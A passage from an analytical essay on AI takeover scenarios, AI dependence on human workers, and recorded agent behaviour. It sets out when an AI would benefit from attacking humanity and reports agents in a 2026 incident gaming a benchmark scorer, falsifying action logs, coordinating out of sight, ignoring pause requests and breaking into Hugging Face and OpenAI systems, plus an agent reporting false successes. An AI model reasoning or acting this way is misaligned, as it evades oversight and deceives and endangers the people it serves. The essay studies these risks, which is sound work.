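Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks less demanding ones may matter more to governments. One measure is the number of people an AI population needs. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AIs running, and Lee agreed. Nobody has counted them, so she would like a researcher to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centres and track how the number shrinks.

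Once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, she argues, it could turn against everyone else and rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers. She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work and a few people doing the rest, like the workers who still pick things up and put them down in a nearly automatic factory. These people would not need to be experts, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do.

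Lee believes something like this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He does not believe thousands of people would be enough. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and work in mines and forests. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do whatever the robots can't. He declined to settle on a total, but mentioned millions, tens of millions and hundreds of millions as possibilities.

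Suppose the chain needs 30 million workers today. If robots did 99% of the work everywhere, the remaining 1% would still occupy 300,000 people. Reducing that to 3,000 would require robots to do 99.99%, the kind of improvement that took Waymo years. Even the 300,000 estimate is too low unless the remaining work divides into full-time jobs. A worker who spends five minutes a day freeing a jammed conveyor in Chile can't spend the rest of the day repairing cables in Norway, so more people are needed when the work is spread across many places. An AI could reduce the number by closing most of the mines and using fewer kinds of product. Today's economy also serves eight billion people, and much of it would be no use to machines.

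### Living off what people left behind

The grid would fail within days, but an AI might not need it. Some of those who expect disaster from AI have proposed a much smaller starting point than Cotra's. In their scenario, everybody has died and one AI remains, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a solar-powered chip and remotely controls two robots. The AI can copy itself whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, and the robots can build more robots out of scrap.

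Supporters of this scenario say that very little would break soon. Solar panels would work for decades. Some GPUs reportedly last for decades too, and an AI that could not replace them would keep them cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain GPUs, and data centres contain far more. Students have built remotely controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum a floor and cook a meal, and a skilled engineer can make a decent mechanical hand from easily bought parts. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but an engineer could keep one running with some wire and car batteries.

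Eventually the AI would need new chips, and supporters expect it to make them in a simpler way than people do. Chip makers print their most advanced patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron beam can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but too slowly for companies to use it for mass production. An AI with no customers and plenty of time could make up for the slow speed by filling warehouses with these machines.

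Sceptics first objected that an AI without people would lose power. That objection applies much less to an AI with its own solar panels than to one in a data centre, and at least one sceptic withdrew it for the solar-powered case, accepting that such an AI could rebuild industry "painfully and slowly". The better objection is that its robots would wear out. Robots made from salvaged car parts would be less reliable and less precise than the robots that built them, and building them would wear out the originals. All the robots might fail before any person or machine could make a new chip.

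The dispute then depends on how much quality each generation loses. Suppose the first two robots each build two working robots before they wear out, and each later generation builds a fifth fewer per robot than the one before. The third and fourth generations after the originals would be the largest, at about eight robots each, and then the numbers would fall because each robot would build less than one replacement. If the loss were 2% per generation, the largest generation would have more than 400,000 robots. Starting with a thousand robots instead of two would make either peak 500 times as high. A single factory or warehouse might hold a thousand robots, so the scenario gets more plausible every year that companies keep selling them.

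Computing power matters just as much. If one chip can run one human-level AI, 100 million salvaged chips could run a million AIs for 600 years, assuming each chip lasts six years in use and doesn't decay in storage. If controlling a robot takes 10,000 chips, as some people think it might, the same chips could run only 100 robot-controlling AIs for that long. Chips do decay in storage, so both figures are generous.

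A proposal for industry on the Moon gives some idea of the order in which an AI would have to develop its own manufacturing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the plan in his newsletter. It would grow a self-sustaining lunar industry from a small number of machines in "just a few decades", over six generations. The first generation makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics and other chemicals follow, and only the sixth generation makes all its own electronics. This supports the view that an AI relying on scavenged equipment would run out of chips rather than solar panels. An AI on Earth would have air, water and plenty of scrap, but unlike the Moon settlers, it couldn't order the parts it was missing.

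A few decades is far less than the 300 to 3,000 years that one sceptic suggested AIs would need to restart robot production after a collapse. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it. The argument does show that a few machines might be able to recover after everyone died, but that no careful AI would risk it if waiting a few years would give it thousands of working factories.

### Whether an AI would spare the people it needs

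AI Impacts takes this dependence as a reason to doubt that an AI would suddenly kill everybody. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would not destroy the system that keeps it running. AI Impacts also answers four possible objections to this argument.

An AI might learn the necessary skills afterwards, but that would be a gamble on abilities it had never tested. Good robot hands would not remove the risk, since most people have excellent hands and still take years to learn a trade. It might practise beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but they are numerous and live all over the world. Finally, it might not care about surviving, but AI Impacts says such an AI would probably not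 have the long-term goals that were supposed to make it want everybody's resources. Still, people do sometimes kill others and then themselves, so AI Impacts thinks this case deserves some thought.

The answer about practice is the weakest, because people may ask AI systems to do this practice. If chip makers and power companies hire AI systems to run their plants, as Cotra expects, the AI would learn the work openly and with permission, so there would be nothing suspicious to detect. A reader commented under the AI Impacts post that the argument doesn't consider how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

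#### When waiting is worth it

An AI that planned well would compare acting now with acting later. Let a be the chance that it could keep itself going if everybody died today, b the chance that it could do so after some years of automation, and h the chance that people shut it down or replace it in the meantime. Assume that an attack would certainly succeed and that the AI has no other options. Attacking now is better only if

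a > (1 − h) × b.

If a is 30% and b is 90%, waiting is better as long as the AI thinks its chance of being stopped is below two in three. Dependence on people therefore restrains an AI that expects to be around later. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has much less reason to wait, so a credible threat to shut it down weakens this protection, though the threat is useful in other ways.

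A mistake by the AI could have the same effect. If its real chance of managing alone was 10% but it believed the chance was 50%, then with b at 90% and an even chance of being stopped, it would attack, because 50% is more than 45%. Everybody would die, and the AI would stop running within weeks. Such an attack would be foolish because the AI depends on people, but people could rely on that dependence for safety only if they were confident that the AI wouldn't misjudge its chances.

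#### Control over living people

The formula also leaves out the most attractive option for an AI that needs workers, which is to keep them alive and make them work. Cotra says an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Thompson's taxing AI does the same on a smaller scale. Conquerors rarely need to kill many people to rule them. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

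Workers might not even know they were obeying an AI. A reader commenting on an earlier article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff pick and pack items as a computer directs. If a hostile AI took over that computer, the staff could send goods wherever the AI wanted without noticing. Lee had trouble seeing how an AI could get from there to taking over the world. In the same discussion, he imagined an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wants a robot army. In most developed countries it would need a permit for a big factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to recruit skilled people, who would work out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government. On a deserted island, it would have to build ports and airports first. Many small hidden workshops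 could make small arms, but he thinks a global war would take larger equipment and larger sites.

An AI that needs a large workforce has to keep those workers ignorant or loyal. This is a stronger protection than the one AI Impacts describes, because it doesn't rely on the AI's good judgement. The protection is weaker if the AI governs through institutions that people already obey, as Cortés and Pizarro did for a time, because the workers then have no secret to discover.

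#### RAND's four conditions

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI could kill everybody, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by considering scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change.

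They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The fourth condition is needed because people are so numerous and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand could revive the species. The AI would have to keep hunting down isolated communities while society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the report as saying that, with today's technology, the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before it finished.

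The condition that an AI must be able to survive without human maintainers fits some threats better than others. The Sociable's summary of the climate scenario lists only three requirements, and this is not one of them, probably because the most potent greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the harm would continue even if the AI didn't. Vermeer's team judged that producing enough of these gases in secret would be immensely challenging. An AI indifferent to its own survival could meet the three requirements, and its dependence on people would give it no reason to hold back.

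RAND's conditions are also conditions for extinction, but the process leading to it might become irreversible much earlier. An AI that already controlled governments and armies would not need a weapon that could kill everybody at once, and it could spend centuries becoming self-sufficient. Its dependence on people during that time would affect how it treated them and for how long, but would not give them back control.

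#### Keeping machines dependent on purpose

If an AI's dependence on people protects them, they could try to preserve it. Lee would rather keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure than try to ensure that nobody ever creates a hostile AI. In an earlier article, he observed that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and one reader proposed banning any that could. Another suggested allowing repair robots only if an operator on site controlled them, and thought this might still be economical if one person supervised ten robots. The first reader doubted that inspectors could tell whether a robot had a wireless connection, but thought they could see how skilful its hands were. A third reader objected that such restrictions would give up a lot of productivity, and preferred to work on making AI share human goals.

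Any such rule would have to take effect before capable robots are widely deployed. If companies had already put them into mines, power stations and chip plants, an AI's dependence on people could end much faster than it took to build the machines, because new software can reach existing robots almost at once. In a separate paper, RAND tells policymakers to prepare for the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. It recommends acting before companies have fully deployed the technology, but acknowledges that no straightforward regulation would limit the risky combinations of robotics and AI without also holding back innovation.

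## What AI agents have done so far

Nobody has yet built the AI systems that Yudkowsky, Cotra and Lee argue about, but since 2025 companies and researchers have recorded what existing AI agents do when they need something for a task. Most of these agents are language models that can use software tools over many steps. They have run shops, hired people, broken into computers and proved theorems, nearly always for a goal a person gave them.

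### Buying and hiring

In 2025 Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit by selling popular products "that you can buy from wholesalers." So people chose the method as well as the goal. The agent quickly found online suppliers for unusual items that staff requested, but Anthropic judged that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. For example, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

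Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a browser for comparing suppliers and a record of what the agent had paid for each item. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to stricter procedures, which required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent still could not pay for anything itself, so a human had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

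A separate agent designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls to order. The designs were new, but the goods were made with known methods, so by the OECD's test this was a use of existing technology. Andon Labs bought the shop one new piece of equipment, a laser etching machine that made it easier to earn a profit on tungsten cubes with logos.

After a staff member reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper agent offered that person $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to become its security officer. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Nobody had suggested hiring a guard, so this is slight evidence that such a model turns to human labour for physical problems, though it had no hands or cameras and few other options. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's troubles arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did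 business like a friend who wants to be nice. The shopkeeper is therefore a poor guide to how an AI with aims of its own would bargain.

In a later experiment, Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold things on behalf of staff. Anthropic reports that one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, after the person it worked for had said it could buy itself something for under $5.

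Yudkowsky's takeover story and Cotra's scenario of a small human workforce both need people who will do physical work for an AI. On 1 February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a service where AI agents can post such tasks and pay people to do them. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, nearly 600,000 people have registered.

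Sign-ups are a bad measure of the work done. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that RentAHuman claimed more than 70,000 workers when it had about 70 agents and researchers could find only 83 visible worker profiles. One $40 errand to collect something from the post attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. In its first weeks, the site seems to have had enough willing people but too few agents with paid work to offer.

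The company's own account, on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is more favourable. It mentions a laundromat that an AI manages, and jobs collecting data for AI and robotics companies, such as recording household chores. These workers could supply some of the missing data on manual work that Cotra's forecast for robots depends on, and hiring them would then help to develop machines that replace human labour. So far, however, it is companies rather than AI agents that are buying this data work and developing the robots.

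### Copying, and breaking in

An agent could also try to get computing power for copies of itself. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities involved in self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that define it), copying the model onto other computers, and keeping it running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers and copy weights past simple defences, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

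The institute concluded that these models, which date from early 2025, were not yet a credible threat. Later models can probably do more. The institute set every task and tested the abilities separately, so the tests measured skill and not whether a model would try. The models' trouble with identity checks fits what Salib and Goldstein say about the law, since an AI that cannot sign up for an account needs a person who can. All four abilities are ways of using existing computers, so a model could pass every test without inventing anything.

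In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. The hackers, whom Anthropic identified as a group backed by the Chinese state, succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. It relied overwhelmingly on security-testing programs that anybody can download. The attackers' new contribution was the software that linked these programs to Claude and divided the job into small tasks.

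Claude also reported successes it had not had, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its findings. The campaign is good evidence that an AI with ordinary tools can now do most of the work in a break-in. It is not evidence about what an AI would steal for itself, because it was the spies who wanted the information.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went further because nobody had asked for it. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. Each task requires the agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of these were impossible because the flaw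 could not be exploited.

OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers, but let them install software from one internal package store. Agents discovered they could leave notes for each other in the store and used it as a message board. An agent left the first note in May, during training, asking the others for a missing file. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, which erased the board, but agents set up another as soon as the tests resumed.

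METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Cotra worked on with two other researchers, counted about 1,200 agents on the new board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents used a great deal that already existed. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and they worked from somebody else's rented cloud application. They also found previously unknown flaws in the software of both Hugging Face and OpenAI. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

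#### Inventing ways to cheat

The break-in grew out of a research programme. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took four hours to find a universal cheat. They had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days looking for ways to make the cheat look legitimate.

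Some agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to get the test to load them. Others built tools to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found signs of these tools in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials. Agents that expected to fail anyway gave up their own runs to find out what the scorer did. Much of this would count as inventing under the definitions used here, because the results were uncertain in advance and some of the methods were new, though the agents were inventing ways to seize things.

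The effort also gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its flag, and the cheat from the first evening would have passed. The agents overestimated what further research would bring them and rarely considered stopping. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. On the impossible ones, the agents could only cheat or give up.

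Accounts of the motive behind the incident differ. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation has better evidence, because its team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. However, its researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they say are often unreliable.

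In both accounts, the attack began with a task that people set. But OpenAI also noticed that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and sought access, credentials and information that might be useful to the whole group. These aims resemble the intermediate goals Bostrom predicted.

#### How well the agents cooperated

Karnofsky assumes that hundreds of millions of AI copies would work together, whereas Gans and Salib give reasons for an AI to fear other AIs. The July agents did cooperate. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents developed shared signals for asking others to wait or vetoing a plan. Agents could benefit from each other's work because they were all trying to fool the same scorer, and METR also found that they were generally inclined to help "peers".

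Some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. A few refused to take part on ethical grounds, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI believes the agents got the habit of communicating from training in which it let agents delegate work to each other. All the agents came from one company, and a single model did most of the damage. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is therefore evidence that similar agents with compatible goals can organise themselves, but it has little bearing on AIs with conflicting goals, which are Gans and Salib's concern.

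#### Conditions that people set

OpenAI never meant to release the main model, which ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and control software. It also says that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

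METR spent six days at OpenAI and examined events between 7 and 13 July. It could not question the main model, and it did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI did look at training. It found that attempts to probe the systems around a task had become more common during one of the runs that produced the model, and that training had rewarded them. The ExploitGym tasks then required break-ins, so an agent with that training was more likely to steal a password than to rent a server.

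### Research on request

AI companies also use agents to invent, especially in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

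These figures measure effort. Much of the agents' output was code, technical help and the monitoring of experiments, and very little was high-level planning. People still decide which ideas to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI used another AI to judge which tasks had succeeded. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

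Anthropic has reported something similar. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code has become the slowest step, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share f of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

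times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project and agents make it ten times as fast. The project as a whole then runs about 1.6 times as fast, and even instant code would give no more than 1.7. An agent's share of the code is therefore a poor measure of its share of the inventing.

#### Theorems

Mathematics is a clearer case, because a proof is either new or not, and finding one doesn't require a laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a success, the total was about 32 hours per family, which is still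 very little for an open problem.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The earlier Navier–Stokes proof had taken a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three of its AI-generated mathematics papers within 24 hours because they contained errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, but worries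 about the unchecked majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

A Lean version of a proof does not remove all doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the checked proof is probably sound. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It has not let outside readers see one of them, a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics. Another, which could matter to software agents, is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is correct, faster algorithms may be possible than most experts believed, though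 it would not necessarily provide a useful one.

These results also build on other people's work. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or major progress on, ten open problems. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes equations, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Infobae.

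OpenAI set up the evaluation, so the manuscripts are evidence that a model can invent, but not that it would choose to. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the problems itself, because they were too specific or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already find promising questions, an important part of research that OpenAI says its people still do. Even then, it would have been looking for theorems because someone had asked it to.

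### A narrow sample

Every agent described here works through software, so it would have needed people to build a better battery or a robot hand. That alone makes current agents look like users of existing industry. Their training adds to this impression, because the human-written text and code they learn from mostly describe methods people already use. A system that could run its own laboratory, or that had learned largely from its own experiments, might behave differently.

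Whether an agent gains from inventing a method also depends on how long the research takes. By the break-even formula, an agent that runs for eight hours and spends half its budget developing a method three times as productive gains only if the research takes less than about six and a half hours. That is enough time to write a new script or find a trick for fooling a scorer.

The message board let short-lived agents together carry out projects that no single agent had time for. An agent's posts remained after its run ended, and the agent that started the board handed its research to a later one with the same task and a larger budget. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left, since these had the least to lose, and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably end their own runs.

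The record also depends on what companies notice and publish. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with the security problem in July did not know how much it mattered. A shop that loses money on tungsten cubes makes a good story, but an agent that quietly used a borrowed password to finish a task might leave no public trace.

None of these cases let an agent choose freely between developing a method and buying or taking an equivalent one, knowing the cost of each. Anthropic's shopkeeper had instructions to buy, the July agents had instructions to break in, and OpenAI's mathematical model had a list of problems. Researchers could test this choice with present agents, for example by giving them a fixed computing budget, a slow program and the option to license a faster one at a range of prices. If agents wrote their own program whenever that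 was cheaper, it would suggest that they rely on existing tools elsewhere because of cost, and that they would invent more if inventing became cheaper.

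## What an observer would see under each strategy

Researchers who offered an agent a slow program and a licence for a faster one would know the prices and could read every step the agent took. People watching an AI outside a laboratory would have much less information, perhaps orders, bills, access logs and complaints from theft victims. They would have to infer from these whether the AI wanted better technology and how it was trying to get it.

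Buying better technology serves the goal Bostrom calls technological perfection just as well as inventing it does. A purchase can therefore be evidence of that goal, but only if the AI bought something better than it already had. An AI that rents a hundred more servers of the same type is seeking more resources, and may or may not also be seeking better technology.

### The traces

| Strategy | Trace | Who might notice | Ordinary explanation |
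|---|---|---|---|
| Using what exists | Purchases and contracts | Suppliers, banks | A company is buying what it needs |
| Using what exists | New accounts, rented servers | Cloud companies | A programmer is testing software |
| Using what exists | Influence on people or policy | Whoever the AI approaches | Advertising or lobbying |
| Using what exists | Intrusions | The system's owner | None, though the culprit may be a person |
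| Inventing | Unexplained research computing | The developer | Somebody forgot to record a project |
| Inventing | Experiments and prototypes | Laboratory staff, inspectors | Commercial research |

Purchases leave the most records and raise the least suspicion. A supplier keeps an invoice for every pump it sells, but the invoice looks the same whether an AI is buying for plans of its own or ordering parts for a water company. An AI that influences people may leave no record except a conversation, and the person it influenced may believe the idea was their own.

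Intrusions are the easiest of these traces to recognise as a problem because they have no honest business explanation. But they don't show whose aim the intruder was serving. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported, an AI did most of the work for human hackers, so an investigator who identified the AI would still have had to find the people.

Research looks odd in a different way, because it uses computing time and materials for months and mostly fails. On a developer's own servers, staff can compare the jobs that ran with the jobs people requested. A cloud company can't do this because it sees only a paying customer. Physical experiments need deliveries and staff, and a half-working prototype is hard to disguise.

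An AI that hires a laboratory to do its research leaves evidence of a purchase. The staff know the work is new but not what it is for, and the bank has a record of a payment for testing services. If the AI splits the project among ten laboratories, each receives one ordinary order.

Another reason trade is a poor clue to an AI's further aims is that scarcity alone may lead agents with many different goals to trade. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents needed energy to keep running and had limited resources. Without any economic instructions, they produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated over access to opportunities. The researchers had built the scarcity and the chances to produce into the environment, so this may not happen elsewhere.

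Toolmaking has become ordinary too. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers publish these tools on MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to things like a calendar, a web browser or a bank account. AI helped to write 6% of the new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. An observer who took every AI-written tool as a sign of a self-directed research project would now suspect most new ones. Most of them are probably not inventions by the OECD's test.

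Public records of tools can still give some warning. Tools that let an agent change something outside itself, for example by sending an email or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the 16 months. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own. Stein tracked payment tools in a trial with the UK government's financial authorities. However, download counts don't show whether an agent ever used a tool, and public records miss anything an AI writes and keeps to itself.

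### A year without a project

Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that an advanced AI has better technology as one of its intermediate goals. They then watch it for a year and see no technology project that it began on its own initiative. How much should this change their estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer once they have estimated two chances. Let a be the chance of a year with no visible project if the AI has the goal, and b the chance if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, their belief that it has the goal should become

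a / (a + b).

The numbers that follow are invented. If b is 0.95, there is a 5% chance that the observers will see what looks like such a project even though the AI has no such goal, for example because they mistake an employee's work for the AI's.

If an AI with the goal would start inventing straight away, a quiet year would be surprising, so let a be 0.2. The belief then falls from 50% to 0.2 / 1.15, or about 17%. If the AI would first use existing technology, an observer should expect a quiet year, so let a be 0.9. The belief then falls only to 0.9 / 1.85, or about 49%. The absence of invention is therefore weak evidence against instrumental convergence if a capable AI would begin with existing industry.

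| What an AI with the goal would do | Chance of no visible project | Belief after a quiet year | Belief after seeing a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent first | 0.2 | 17% | 94% |
| Use what exists first | 0.9 | 49% | 67% |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.55 | 37% | 90% |
| Invent first, but hide most of the work | 0.7 | 42% | 86% |

If observers start out thinking the two strategies are equally likely, a quiet year also raises their estimate of the chance that an AI with the goal would use existing means first, from 50% to 82%. So the year changes their opinion about the AI's strategy more than their opinion about its goal.

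Secrecy has much the same effect as patience. If an AI started inventing at once but observers had only a 30% chance of noticing, finding nothing for a year would leave their belief at 42%. They can improve on this only by searching better, because finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to detect invention.

If the yearly chances stayed the same and the years were independent, five quiet years would reduce the belief to less than 0.1% in the invent-first case, but only to 43% in the other. The chances would probably change, though. An AI that had spent four years acquiring laboratories would have less reason to put off using them, so a fifth quiet year should count for more than the first.

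An AI that uses existing means would do things that companies do constantly, such as licensing better software. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI has the goal, and the chance of seeing such a purchase is 0.9 with the goal and 0.8 without it, seeing one raises that 50% chance only to 53%.

### A claim that fits either outcome

Critics can use the same arithmetic against the thesis. If a year spent on research would support the claim that AIs seek better technology, but a year spent acquiring existing technology would hardly count against it, the claim may not predict much. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, follows this pattern. It cites a review that found no clear case of full intentional power-seeking in current systems, and attributes this to the systems' immaturity rather than to a mistake in the theory.

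That explanation could be true. Someone who predicted in 1850 that people would fly would have been right to ignore fifty years without aeroplanes. But supporters can use the explanation to dismiss any negative result until they name the abilities an AI would need before its failure to seek power counted against them. The claim that an AI will use existing technology first needs a similar condition, which the break-even formula can supply. If a project would clearly pay for itself within the AI's time horizon, no licence was available at a better price, and the AI knew this but still did nothing, patience would not explain its inaction.

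Bayes' rule also limits how far supporters can protect the thesis. In the case where the AI uses existing means first, observers have a 92.5% chance of a quiet year, which lowers their belief by a little over one percentage point, and a 7.5% chance of seeing a project, which raises it by about 17 points. The expected loss and gain cancel. Supporters who insist that a quiet year is no evidence must accept that a project would be no evidence either, because a quiet year would have to be equally likely whether the thesis is true or false, and so would a project.

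Bostrom's own statement is hard to test because he predicts an AI's goals and not its actions, which might even rely on undiscovered physics. He also allows that a technology can take more resources than it is worth. His statement is therefore consistent with an AI that invents technology, one that buys it, and one that does neither because it would take too many resources.

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom writes as if the first implied the second, and many later writers, such as Tarsney, define instrumental convergence by usefulness alone.

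Thorstad is writing about power, but the same division works for technology. Engineers and economists can establish that a faster algorithm would help an AI play chess, make paperclips or calculate digits of pi, regardless of what AIs do in a given year. But a year in which AIs don't pursue faster algorithms is relevant to whether they will. If an argument moves from one claim to the other without saying so, it can seem that AI behaviour isn't evidence about either, when that is true only of the claim about usefulness.

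He doubts the step because agents usually care about several things at once, which is also the point of his bank-robbery example. This matters less for technology when the better method harms nobody. For example, an AI that cares about fairness has no reason to refuse a faster sorting program, though it might refuse to steal one.

He also disputes a mathematical argument for the step. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most agents do better by keeping their options open. In their model, an agent moves between states and gets a reward in each. It might choose between a room with several states and a shutdown state that it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards to states, if the rewards are swapped around in the ways the theorem allows, the room is the better choice at least as often as shutdown is.

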